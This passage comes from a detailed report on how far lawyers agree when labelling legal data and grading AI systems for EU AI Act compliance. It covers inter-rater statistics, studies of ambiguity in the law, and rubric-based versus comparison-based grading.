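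This explanation fits one test of the AI models, in which GPT-4o's weighted kappa with the median grader was 0.775 when it was given the relevant article and 0.654 when it wasn't. GPT-4o may have learned the Act in training, or it may have detected bad engineering practice without using the law. If it did the latter, some of the graders' agreement may also have been about engineering.

### Comparing a model with a panel of three

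Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best 2025 model in this test, had a weighted kappa of 0.863 with the graders' median score. This kappa isn't comparable with the graders' alpha of 0.651, partly because a panel's median varies less than any one grader's score.

The score also depends on the weighting. Marino and colleagues used squared weights, which count an error of one point a sixteenth as much as an error of four. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 documents, so its small errors lowered its score only slightly.

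The reliability formula gives a rough idea of what a fair comparison would look like. Suppose one grader's reliability is 0.651 and the panel's label is the mean of three graders:

R₃ = 3 × 0.651 / (1 + 2 × 0.651) ≈ 0.85

The panel's reliability of 0.85 is the expected correlation between its grades and those of a second, independent panel of three. The expected correlation with the panel would be √0.85, or about 0.92, for a faultless system and √(0.651 × 0.85), or about 0.74, for one further grader from the same population.

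| Compared with a panel of three | Expected correlation if one grader's reliability is 0.651 | If it is 0.786 |
|---|---|---|
| One further grader | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| A second panel of three | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| A faultless system | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank correlation with the median was 0.856. On the first set of figures, the model did better than one more grader would have, about as well as a second panel, and worse than a faultless system. With 120 documents, its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.90, so the comparisons with one more grader and with a faultless system are fairly secure if the assumptions hold.

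The second column shows how much the results depend on the two unusual graders. If typical lawyers agree as closely as the other four graders did, another lawyer's grades would have an expected correlation of 0.85 with a panel's, which is almost the same as the model's result. The comparison isn't exact, because the model was scored against panels that included the two unusual graders.

All these figures are approximate. The formula assumes that Krippendorff's alpha can stand in for one grader's reliability and that graders err independently. It also applies to a mean, but Marino and colleagues used a median. One extreme score has little effect on a median, so theirs may have been more reliable than the formula suggests.

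Marino and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which a model replaces each human grader in turn. Using 60 documents and the same three graders, they compared the model's score and the replaced grader's score with those of the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at least as close to the other two 91% of the time, and it passed as a substitute for each of the three graders. GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two of the three, and the other seven models passed for none. Although the 91% counts ties in the model's favour and three graders are a small sample of lawyers, the best model does well in this like-for-like comparison.

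The average model did less well. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.624 to 0.863 across the ten models, and several were lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a document a higher score than the median grader 54% of the time and a lower score less than 2% of the time. In this respect it resembled the more generous of the two unusual graders.

### Privacy policies and the risk classes of the AI Act

An agent that handles personal data may have to work out what a privacy policy allows. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues found a gap between what policies mean and what users understand by them, which they argue may be wide enough to make the policies legally unfair and deceptive. Experts and trained analysts can disagree about the policies too. The clauses of a policy often depend on one another and may be spread over several documents, and the law supplies default rules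 where the text doesn't address an issue. Two lawyers may therefore interpret the same sentence differently because only one has connected it to a clause elsewhere.

*Taking disagreements into consideration* describes tests of how disagreement among annotators affects machine learning, using OPP-115, a collection of annotated privacy policies. The researchers compared ways of combining several annotators' labels into one. Under majority voting, a passage counts as describing data sharing only if most annotators say so, while under the union method one annotator is enough. Models performed better when annotators agreed more on the labels. The models may have learned more from clearer labels, or the passages on which people agree may be easier for everyone. If those passages are easier, a benchmark restricted to them would overstate how well a model reads an ordinary policy.

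Under the AI Act, legal experts can disagree about a system's risk class, which determines the duties that apply to it, before they look for a breach. *AI Act* (2023), a study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, used drafts of the Act to classify 106 business systems. It classified 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

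Some of the doubts came from the wording. For example, the draft covered systems that allocate tasks to workers, but it was unclear how allocating a task differs from recommending one. It was also unclear whether software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance is a "safety component" of a machine it is not part of. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* reports that a lack of information about some systems also contributed to their unclear classification. A lawyer who could question the developer might have settled those cases without any change in the law.

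The 40% figure gives an idea of what could happen if a benchmark allowed no "unclear" option. It doesn't measure disagreement, though, and the study left open whether different people would classify the systems the same way. If two lawyers agreed on the 64 classified systems but, having to choose between high and low risk, agreed on only half of the other 42, they would agree on 85 of the 106, or about 80%. That matches the two lawyers' rate of agreement on the 100 transcripts, and the split model gives almost the same mix of clear and contested cases.

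People with different interests might also resolve doubtful cases in opposite directions. The appliedAI study assumed that a company in doubt would treat its system as high-risk to be safe. Discussions with European institutions, however, indicated that most of the unclear systems could belong in the lower-risk class. A benchmark labelled by cautious company lawyers might therefore be systematically stricter than one labelled by officials.

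The appliedAI Institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final version of the Act. It classified the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German start-ups by combining legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. It could not conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11%. The fall from 40% is encouraging, but the method and the kind of system had also changed, so the final text may not be the reason for it.

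If a benchmark asked for only one risk class per AI system, two lawyers could give different answers and both be right. A chatbot that screens job applicants, for example, can be high-risk because it affects employment and also be subject to the transparency duties of the limited-risk class because it talks to people. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested a web tool for classifying AI systems on 78 industrial practitioners and allowed it to return both classes.

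Lawyers can also agree on a system's class and still miss something. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) describes how a team of computer scientists and a legal scientist classified systems. Only the computer scientists recognised some of the high-risk cases, and only the legal scientist recognised others. A panel of only lawyers might be unanimous about a system because none of them understood what it did.

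### Training, stand-ins for lawyers and rare breaches

Graders' training varied widely between these studies. *MAUD*'s students had at least 70 hours, and the students who annotated EU legislation went through more than ten rounds. Marino and colleagues' graders attended one session. Beauchemin and colleagues' students had two meetings and 15 practice sentences, and could spend no more than five minutes on each pair. Longer training can raise agreement, but it may do so by teaching everyone the same convention for doubtful cases, which a lawyer without that training might reject.

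Many of the graders were not practising lawyers. Marino and colleagues accepted people with general legal training because few experts on the AI Act were willing and able to do so much labelling. Students may disagree more than practitioners because they know less, or they may disagree less because they have recently had the same teaching. There is little evidence on how experience affects agreement. Martin and colleagues found a lower Cronbach's alpha among senior lawyers than among juniors, and took this as a sign that experienced lawyers approach contracts in more varied ways. But if there were fewer seniors than juniors, the seniors' alpha would have been lower even with the same agreement between individuals. Experience doesn't guarantee agreement, since Roitblat and colleagues' two teams of experienced reviewers had a kappa of only 0.238.

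The graders also had less information than a lawyer would have in practice. Beauchemin and colleagues' students saw isolated sentences without the rest of the contract, and Marino and colleagues' graders saw one excerpt about each system. Compliance experts told Marino and colleagues that a real assessment often involves a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. When a document leaves out a fact, one grader may assume the best and another the worst, and a single question to the developer could resolve the disagreement. But real assessors may also disagree about which questions to ask, and a study that gives every grader the same fixed document can't measure that.

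The rarity of breaches may matter most for grading agents. Suppose two lawyers are each right about 91% of the time, whether or not there is a breach, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 83 cases in 100. If half the cases are real breaches, as they might be in a purpose-built benchmark, their kappa is 0.66. If only five in 100 are, as in a sample of routine transcripts, raw agreement is still 83% but kappa falls to 0.27, even though the lawyers are just as accurate. In the second sample, each lawyer flags about 13 transcripts in 100, and about nine of those are false alarms.

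## How to tell lawyers' errors from real ambiguity in the law

Agreement figures measure how often lawyers differ, but not whether any of them made a mistake. Courts have the same difficulty when two sides read a text differently. The usual test, which Bryan Garner gives in *Ambiguity in Law*, is whether the text allows more than one reasonable interpretation. Garner notes that disagreement alone doesn't prove that it does.

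Judges disagree about whether conflicting court decisions are evidence of ambiguity. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) describes a 1934 Ohio decision that an insurance clause is ambiguous once courts in many places have given it conflicting meanings. In 1992 a federal court applying Ohio law rejected that argument in a case about whether fumes from a leaking furnace were "pollution", and decided for itself that the policy was clear.

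Researchers have an advantage over courts here, because they can ask lawyers to label the same cases again or bring in more lawyers.

### Repeat labels, second looks and clusters

The simplest test is to have a lawyer label the same cases twice, far enough apart to forget the first answers. Suppose two lawyers disagree on 20 of 100 transcripts, and one of them later labels all 100 again. If the disagreements came from lapses of attention, that lawyer will lapse on different transcripts the second time, and the lawyer's two sets of labels will match on only about 80. If the lawyer instead reads "necessary" data more strictly than the other does, the two sets will be nearly identical.

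A lawyer who gives the same answer each time may still be misreading the law, so consistency rules out carelessness but not error. Inconsistency does not prove carelessness either, because a lawyer who thinks both answers are defensible may choose differently each time.

Researchers can also tell lawyers which cases they disagreed on and ask them to look again. A lawyer who overlooked a clause will usually notice it on a second reading, while one who gave the clause less weight has no reason to change the label. But people also change their answers to fit in, so a changed label doesn't prove that the first one was an error.

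Another clue is where the disagreements fall. Lapses can happen on any transcript, but an ambiguous provision should keep dividing lawyers whenever it comes up. Two or three lawyers couldn't separate the possible explanations of the 80% agreement. Five can, because each explanation predicts a different mix of votes on the 100 transcripts:

| Explanation of the 80% agreement | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two |
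|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| About half clear cases, the rest leaning 70 to 30 | 60.5 | 18.5 | 21 |
| 60 clear cases, 40 evenly contested | 62.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

When five lawyers answer the same question, independent mistakes usually produce four-to-one votes, while ambiguous questions produce more three-to-two votes. But difficult questions that have a right answer will also produce more close votes, just as accountants would disagree most about the hardest sums. Someone therefore has to read the disputed cases and decide whether both answers are defensible.

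### Which parts of disagreement a panel removes

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about unwanted variation in professional judgement, divides disagreement into three parts. The first is a constant difference in severity, as when one lawyer scores every document lower than another. The second is the same lawyer's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. The third is lasting differences over particular cases, as when one lawyer is stricter than others about data governance and more lenient about cybersecurity.

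If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

V = S + C + O

S is the variance due to severity, C the variance due to lasting differences over particular cases, and O the variance due to the occasion. A single score has variance V = S + C + O. If n lawyers, drawn at random, score a case once each, their mean score has variance V / n, so all three parts shrink. If one lawyer scores the same case n times, the variance of the mean is S + C + O / n, so only O, the part due to inconsistency, shrinks. When S, C and O all equal 1, the variance is 3 for a single score, 2.33 for the mean of one lawyer's three scores, and 1 for the mean of three lawyers' scores.

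A panel does not remove mistakes that all its members share, and if the same panel labels a whole benchmark, its average severity affects every label. Researchers can correct for severity more cheaply by subtracting each grader's average score, provided the graders saw similar cases. They could do this for the two unusual graders in Marino and colleagues' study, but it would be a mistake if the strict grader was right about what the AI Act requires.

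The case-by-case differences are the hardest to interpret, because they may be individual misreadings or equally defensible readings of the law.

### Law students who disagreed with themselves

Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024) tried both repeat labels and second looks in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*. Eight third-year law students, in groups of two or three, marked features such as exceptions and obligations in 200 provisions, each from a different EU regulation. The students first worked independently. Each then learned where the group had disagreed and reconsidered those labels, without seeing the others' answers or conferring. Finally, one of the researchers corrected the labels that still conflicted.

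The table gives Krippendorff's alpha at each stage for some of the features that groups of three marked.

| Feature | First labels | After the students' second look | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Exception | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Obligation | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Consequence of a condition | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Power | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

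Much of the early disagreement about prohibitions probably arose because two of the three students missed several that they recognised once they knew where to look. The students first marked 14, 9 and 8 prohibitions, and after a second look they marked 15, 13 and 12.

Most of the disagreement about powers and rights remained after the second look. For example, a provision that Member States "shall establish a legal and administrative framework" might impose an obligation on governments or give them a power over others. A government that never set up the framework would have broken the rule under either label. Van Dijck and colleagues think better guidelines would help with powers and rights, so some of the ambiguity may have come from these categories rather than from the legislation.

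Other disputes came from missing context. One provision allowed traders to keep selling existing stocks of a product. Some students marked it as an exception, but they couldn't see the general rule, elsewhere in the regulation, that determined whether it was one.

The students later labelled 20 of the provisions again, apparently without remembering them. On obligations, they agreed with their own earlier labels at kappas of 0.39, 0.54 and 0.56, though they had agreed with one another at 0.65 to 0.70. On conditional statements, one student had a kappa of −0.08 with their own earlier labels, but 0.71 and 0.79 with the other two students. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the students often found several readings valid, arguing that careless or confused students would also have disagreed with each other.

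This conclusion is doubtful, because ambiguity alone shouldn't make students agree with themselves less often, on average, than with each other. Even if they choose afresh between two defensible readings each time, any lasting preference a student has for one reading makes that student's own labels more alike. The students may have taken less care in the second round or forgotten some of their training. The 20 provisions may also have been unusually hard, and they contained only three or four examples of some features, so chance could have had a large effect.

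The arbiter was supposed to correct labels only where annotators had misapplied the guidelines, so that any remaining disagreement would be genuine. Instead, agreement became nearly perfect on several features. Van Dijck and colleagues found this suspicious and concluded that the arbiter had probably imposed his own interpretation. A benchmark that relies on a senior lawyer to settle disputes can hide real ambiguity in the same way.

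### Document reviewers who made plain mistakes

The strongest evidence that disagreement is mostly error comes from the review of documents for litigation. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) begins with a game that shows why low agreement doesn't imply that there is no right answer. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 printed letter Ts and had to pick out the ones that were taller than they were wide. They weren't allowed to use a ruler, which would have settled every dispute because each T's height differed from its width by more than 5%. The players' pairwise agreement ranged from 12% to 100%, and their accuracy from 48% to 96%.

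They then looked at real disputes from the 2009 TREC legal exercise. Law students and contract attorneys had marked 49,285 documents as responsive or not to seven mock requests. As in 2008, participating teams could appeal to the senior lawyer responsible for the request. The teams appealed 2,976 labels, and the senior lawyers overturned 2,652, or 89%.

Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned documents, up to 50 of each kind per request, and classified each as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable, meaning that informed, reasonable people might disagree. They judged that the senior lawyer had been clearly right about nearly 90% and clearly wrong about another 5% or so. Only about 5% were arguable, though the two had expected most to be.

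Many of the mistakes were obvious. For a request about document destruction, one reviewer marked as relevant a message that used "rip it to shreds" figuratively. For a request about football, another marked a message about baseball. Other documents were arguable. One discussed deleting spare copies of some credit approval lists, and it was unclear whether that counted as destroying documents.

Grossman and Cormack's finding is good evidence that tired or inattentive reviewers cause much of the disagreement in large document reviews, but weaker evidence about lawyers who study a few cases carefully. The sample contained only labels that a team had chosen to appeal and a senior lawyer had overturned, and both steps probably favoured plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack didn't examine failed appeals, where a senior lawyer may have let an arguable label stand.

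The senior lawyers also had the power to decide what their own requests meant, an authority nobody has over a statute. Each had written the guidelines for their request, in enough detail to cover when a joke about football counted. A document could therefore have a right answer.

The 5% estimate of how many documents were arguable may also be too low, because a senior lawyer can find a document clear after having once decided it the other way. This happened in a small follow-up on the request about document destruction, for which Grossman had been the senior lawyer. Cormack had reread the documents for that request, and he disagreed with her on one and found nine others arguable. Grossman then reread all ten without being told the earlier labels. She repeated her original decision on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. She found eight of Cormack's nine arguable documents clear,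 including the three on which she reversed her decision.

### Experts who were answering different questions

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues tried to work out why two experts disagreed about 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The experts read the facts of each case. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant had invoked, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across the 76 case-article pairs, the average kappa for the highlighted words was only 0.24, though people can highlight different words and still agree about the law.

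Xu and colleagues worked with the two experts to classify the possible causes of disagreement. Some lie in the material. The law may support several readings, the court's staff may have described the facts confusingly, or the experts may lack information they need. Others lie in the experts, who may be careless, differ in background or opinions, or change their minds as the case law develops.

They then chose measurable signs of several of these causes and checked whether agreement was lower where the signs were present.

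| Possible cause | Sign | Average kappa with the sign | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law open to several readings | The court's judges were divided | 0.344 | 0.218 |
| Law open to several readings | The court listed the case as a key case | 0.249 | 0.242 |
| Missing information | The court's database omitted the allegation | 0.086 | 0.278 |
| Missing information | The article was the right to a fair trial, which has many parts | 0.150 | 0.260 |

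Missing information had the clearest effect on agreement. For example, the experts knew that an applicant had invoked the right to a fair trial but not which part of it, so each may have had a different complaint in mind. Most of the allegations missing from the database were secondary, and the experts said they would have read a case differently if they had known which allegation was the main one. The experts also agreed less when the statement of facts was longer.

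The experts did not agree less when either sign of unsettled law was present, and they agreed more on cases that had divided the judges. Xu and colleagues suggest that those rulings may have settled the law by the time the experts read the cases. This is plausible, but it makes a past split among judges a poor sign of present ambiguity. The study therefore can't rule out that unsettled law caused some of the disagreement. Its more useful result is that lawyers can disagree because a question leaves something out, even when the law is clear and nobody has made a mistake.

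*Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes two studies in which agreement also varied with the form of the question. In one, 27 law students matched passages of the court's legal reasoning to a list of factors, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57. In the other, 41 students of law or computer science read only the facts and predicted whether the court had found a violation of the right to a fair trial. Their kappa was about 0.25, and those who had specialised in human rights law agreed less than the other law students. The students in the first study had more training and discussed their work every hour, which may also explain some of the gap. Still, reporting what a court concluded leaves less room for judgement than deciding what it should conclude.

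### Why lawyers are poor judges of what is clear

Experiments on interpretation suggest that lawyers can't reliably point out ambiguous cases, which makes those cases much harder to find.

People's preferences affect what they consider ambiguous. *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2010) notes that people who call a text ambiguous may mean either that they are unsure what it means or that they think readers as a group would disagree about it. When law students said whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous, their answers depended strongly on which outcome they preferred. Their answers didn't show this bias when they said whether other readers would disagree.

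*Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), by the same researchers, found a similar effect on interpretation itself. It surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. One question came from a Supreme Court case about a man who offered to trade his gun for cocaine. The law gave a longer sentence to anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence. The students said which outcome they preferred as policy, then set that preference aside and interpreted the statute. Across the cases, they tended to favour the reading that led to the outcome they wanted. The effect was weaker when they had to say how ordinary readers would understand the text, but it remained when they predicted what a court would do.

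A preference like this is hard to detect with repeat labels or a second look, because a lawyer who dislikes data sharing will probably still dislike it next month. The resulting disagreement would look like a lasting division over the law. But the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous statutes, and preferences presumably have less influence when a text plainly allows only one answer. Bias and ambiguity may therefore often occur in the same cases.

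People also overestimate how many others share their reading. Solan and colleagues asked 120 people in a park about insurance claims of a kind that had divided the courts. In one, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and 60 people said whether "pollution" had caused the harm. Of these, 45% said yes, 42% said no and 13% were undecided. Those who said yes expected 60% of people to agree with them, and those who said no expected 63%. All but six of the 60 were at least moderately confident. Judges given the same scenarios showed the same bias.

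In this experiment, unlike in the surveys of law students, people's answers barely depended on who would benefit. About as many people said "pollution" when that answer meant the insurer had to pay as when it didn't. People can evidently disagree about the meaning of a word without favouring either side.

In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,380 people and 46 sets of insurance scenarios. On the scenarios designed to be controversial, people overestimated agreement with their own answer by about 15 points on average. The researchers had also written versions they thought were clear. Where the researchers expected people to say the policy covered the claim, 89% did, but where they expected people to say it didn't, only 72% did. The researchers concluded that they had shown some of the same bias.

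These were mostly ordinary readers, and lawyers who know the case law may do better. But the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks that keep only the cases their makers consider clear, and about studies in which one or two people decide which disputes are arguable. It also helps explain why Marino and colleagues' graders seldom marked a case as difficult. It would be better to have several lawyers label each case independently and see where they disagree, or at least to ask each lawyer how colleagues would answer.

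### Error, division and deference

Most disagreement seems to come from error when lawyers have to find something in a text or apply detailed instructions to many documents. The answer is usually in the documents, and a second look often finds it. Disagreement lasts longer when lawyers must choose between overlapping categories, such as powers and obligations, or apply a general word to unusual facts, such as "pollution" to contaminated sand. Hart would have expected disagreement in these cases, although Dworkin could reply that a question may have a right answer even if lawyers continue to disagree about it.

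Most compliance questions require lawyers both to establish facts and to judge how the law applies to them. A lawyer judging whether an agent collected more data than necessary may overlook a file the agent opened, which a colleague can point out. The lawyer may also disagree with colleagues about what was necessary. A benchmark that records factual findings separately from the verdict can show which happened. Without such a record, the document review results are weak evidence that most disputes about compliance are mistakes, because responsiveness is usually a much narrower question than compliance.

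Discussion can correct errors, but it can also hide real disagreement, as when a junior lawyer defers to a partner. Van Dijck and colleagues hid each student's labels from the others to reduce this pressure. But when only two students are deciding whether to mark a passage, each can infer the other's answer once they know they disagree.

To check whether lawyers changed their labels during the discussion out of deference, researchers can keep the original labels and ask each lawyer to relabel the disputed cases privately some weeks later. A lawyer who was persuaded should keep the new label, so a return to the original may be a sign of deference.

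They can also have two panels discuss the same cases separately. Suppose each panel reaches unanimous answers on the 20 disputed transcripts. If discussion exposes mistakes, the two panels should mostly agree with each other. If the law is evenly contested and each panel follows its most senior member, the panels will disagree on about ten of the 20.

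## Whether clearer rules, rubrics and comparisons raise agreement

How much lawyers agree also depends on what researchers ask and how they ask it, so redesigning the grading task might raise the ceiling without a larger panel. Researchers have given graders decision charts, split answers into small points, asked for comparisons instead of scores, and rewritten rules or told graders how to read them. Any of these changes can raise agreement by removing mistakes, which improves the labels, or by making every grader ignore the same part of the question. The agreement figure alone doesn't show which has happened.

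### Decision charts and training

For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues had four senior law students sort paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions by style of reasoning. In the "formal" style, a judge applies a rule mechanically, without regard to its social or economic consequences. In the "grand" style, the judge treats the law as open-ended and looks for a decision that makes sense given those consequences. A third label, "none", covered everything else.

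The students labelled paragraphs for a semester, and the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha every week. They discussed the paragraphs that caused the most disagreement and revised the written instructions. Between the fourth and fifth weeks they received a decision chart, which broke the choice of label into a series of guided questions. Agreement rose after that, but the final alpha was only 0.63. With their mix of labels (68% none, 20% grand and 12% formal), an alpha of 0.63 means that two students agreed on roughly 82 paragraphs in 100.

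The chart may not explain all of the rise. The students were also gaining practice, and all four received the chart at once, so there was no group without it. Thalken and colleagues also gave the 2023 version of GPT-4 a prompt based on the chart. Compared with a prompt that only defined the styles, it raised the model's F1 on "none" paragraphs from 0.58 to 0.78 but lowered it on "grand" ones from 0.44 to 0.25. The students may have learned things that weren't in the chart during weeks of discussion, or GPT-4 may have followed the chart's steps badly.

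The students could also mark a label as "low confidence", and the group then discussed it and took a majority vote. They marked only 101 of 2,748 paragraphs this way, or under 4%, although two students would have disagreed on about 18%. Like Marino and colleagues' graders, they seldom recognised when others would disagree with them.

Unusually, some outside evidence supports these labels. Thalken and colleagues trained a language model on them and applied it to opinions issued between 1870 and 2014. Its predictions broadly matched the periods legal historians had already described, in which formal reasoning dominated before the First World War, grand reasoning in the middle of the century, and formal reasoning again from the 1980s. But an average over many paragraphs can be right even if many individual labels are wrong, and a compliance benchmark scores a system on individual cases.

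A compliance chart could easily raise agreement for the wrong reason, because its designer has answered a legal question on the lawyers' behalf. Suppose its first question about "necessary" data is whether the agent used the data in its final answer, and a "no" leads straight to "unnecessary". If an agent opened a customer's file, found nothing useful and closed it, lawyers following the chart would all call the data unnecessary. Without the chart, some of them might have said that the agent had to look in the file to find out whether it was useful.

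### Splitting an answer into small points

A lawyer who gives a long answer a single score has to combine many small judgements, and two lawyers may combine them differently. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, tried to avoid this by having a language model split each answer into self-contained pieces of information called "Legal Data Points". The team, from Amazon Web Services and the legal software company Robin AI, based the method on interviews with four lawyers about how they review each other's work.

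The grader tags each point in the answer as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point the answer left out. The correctness score is the number of correct points divided by the total number of correct and incorrect points. Relevance is an F1 score, which falls when the answer includes irrelevant points or omits important ones.

In one published example, the question is what a contract's payment terms are. The answer makes three points: payment depends on a schedule in another document, invoices are due within 45 days, and an order form may specify different terms. The first two points are tagged as correct and the third as irrelevant, while the supplier's right to suspend its services if the customer doesn't pay is tagged as missing. That gives a correctness of 1 and a relevance of 0.67. But another lawyer could reasonably think that the order form matters and that suspension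 isn't a payment term. With that lawyer's tags, both scores would be 1.

The experiment showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Two legal experts graded answers to 150 questions about contracts, once on a five-point scale and once by tagging points. Their agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. The results for each type of contract imply that these figures are raw agreement, with the experts matching on 115 and then 132 answers for correctness, and on 80 and then 81 for relevance.

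Even the gain in agreement on correctness may partly reflect the scale. An expert who finds nothing wrong with an answer can still give it four out of five, but under the tagging system an answer with no incorrect points always gets full marks. Typically, more than 90% of the answers in the project were fully correct, which would by itself produce high raw agreement. Both experts also saw the same points, so if the software had split a sentence badly or dropped a qualification, the error would have misled them both.

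Splitting a compliance judgement into parts should help most with the factual parts, such as which files an agent opened. Whether it needed to open them is closer to a question of relevance than of correctness. Enguehard and colleagues consider relevance inherently subjective, but argue that the tags at least show which point the experts disagree about. That is useful, even though it doesn't raise the limit that expert disagreement places on grading.

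### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

A strict grader and a lenient one can give the same answer very different scores and still agree on which of two answers is better. Comparisons should therefore remove the effect of differences in strictness, which probably caused much of the disagreement among Marino and colleagues' graders.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested grading by comparison against grading by rubric on 30 legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks resemble work at large American law firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with between 2 and 26 criteria for awarding or deducting points.

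Nobody has an independent measure of how good a legal memo is, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. Claude wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level. The researchers judged grading methods by how well they recovered the intended order.

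The 51 lawyers who graded the answers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons in total.

| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
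| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| The same for the 16 transactional tasks | 0.858 | −0.094 |
| The same for the 14 litigation tasks | 0.964 | 0.429 |
| Share of individual judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time for one evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 makes individual lawyers look more reliable than they were, because it comes largely from combining many weak judgements. Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels, correlated that ranking with the intended one, and averaged the results over the 30 tasks. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each of 17 independent judgements has a 66.9% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons did about that well, putting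 a pair of levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair.

Averaging didn't do the same for the rubrics. Yang and colleagues explain that pooled rubric scores settle on the order the criteria produce, so adding lawyers won't correct that order if it's wrong. When they compared two answers from different quality levels on a single criterion, both answers earned the same points about three quarters of the time. The criteria often couldn't distinguish an excellent treatment of an issue from a good one. One rubric had only two criteria, which can hardly separate three levels of quality. Better rubrics might have produced much better results, so this is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

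The experiment provides much less evidence on whether comparisons raise agreement, because the lawyers rarely saw the same versions. Different lawyers scored the same answer with a rubric only 206 times, with an agreement statistic of 0.442, and compared the same pair only three times. Yang and colleagues instead checked how often a lawyer preferred the same level as the majority of the other lawyers who had compared those two levels on that task. Lawyers matched the majority in only 66.2% of comparisons.

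Any two of these lawyers preferred the same level only 55.3% of the time. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of preferring the higher level, two lawyers would agree on 0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%, of comparisons. The observed agreement is no better than this, although differences between the versions must have caused some of the disagreement. Comparisons by a large panel can evidently recover an order even when individual lawyers agree very little.

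The answers had another flaw as a test of judgement, because the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. An excellent answer was typically about twice as long as an intermediate one. Someone who always picked the longer answer without reading either would have recovered the intended order more often than any lawyer in the study, and two people who did this would always have agreed with each other.

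Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons after reversing the difference in length. They kept the excellent answer and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer by about as much as the old one had been shorter. The share of comparisons that the excellent answer won fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To separate the effect of length (L) from everything else (Q), they assumed that reversing the lengths changed only the sign of L:

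before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. The excellent answers originally had a 20.3 percentage point advantage over an even split, and about 66% of that is associated with length. The true share could plausibly be from about 44% to 94%. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may cover more exceptions. Rewriting the weaker answer to reach a target length may also have made it better or worse in other ways. Still, the lawyers preferred the longer answer more than half the time when it was meant to be the worse one.

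The most experienced lawyers matched the intended ranking least often. Those with at least 20 years' experience preferred the higher-level answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The more experienced lawyers may have paid less attention to length or defined excellence differently from Claude's instructions. That group had only seven lawyers, so a few individuals could also explain the gap.

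Comparisons are also hard to use for grading compliance because they rank conduct without establishing whether any of it is lawful. Lawyers would probably agree that an agent that copied 50 customer records did something worse than an agent that copied five, but they might still disagree about whether either agent broke the law. To grade compliance from a ranking, researchers would have to find the point in it where conduct becomes unlawful, and lawyers could disagree about that point just as they do about single cases.

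Comparisons suit questions of quality better, and *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) uses them for that purpose. The benchmark covers work such as litigation, arbitration and civil legal aid, and ranks answers by the preferences of several attorneys. It treats quality as something experts may reasonably disagree about, and proposes a separate leaderboard of AI systems for each attorney. A law firm could sensibly choose the system that suits its partners' taste, but it couldn't choose a compliance score that way, because a regulator isn't bound by the favourite attorney's reading of the law.

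### Telling graders how to read a rule

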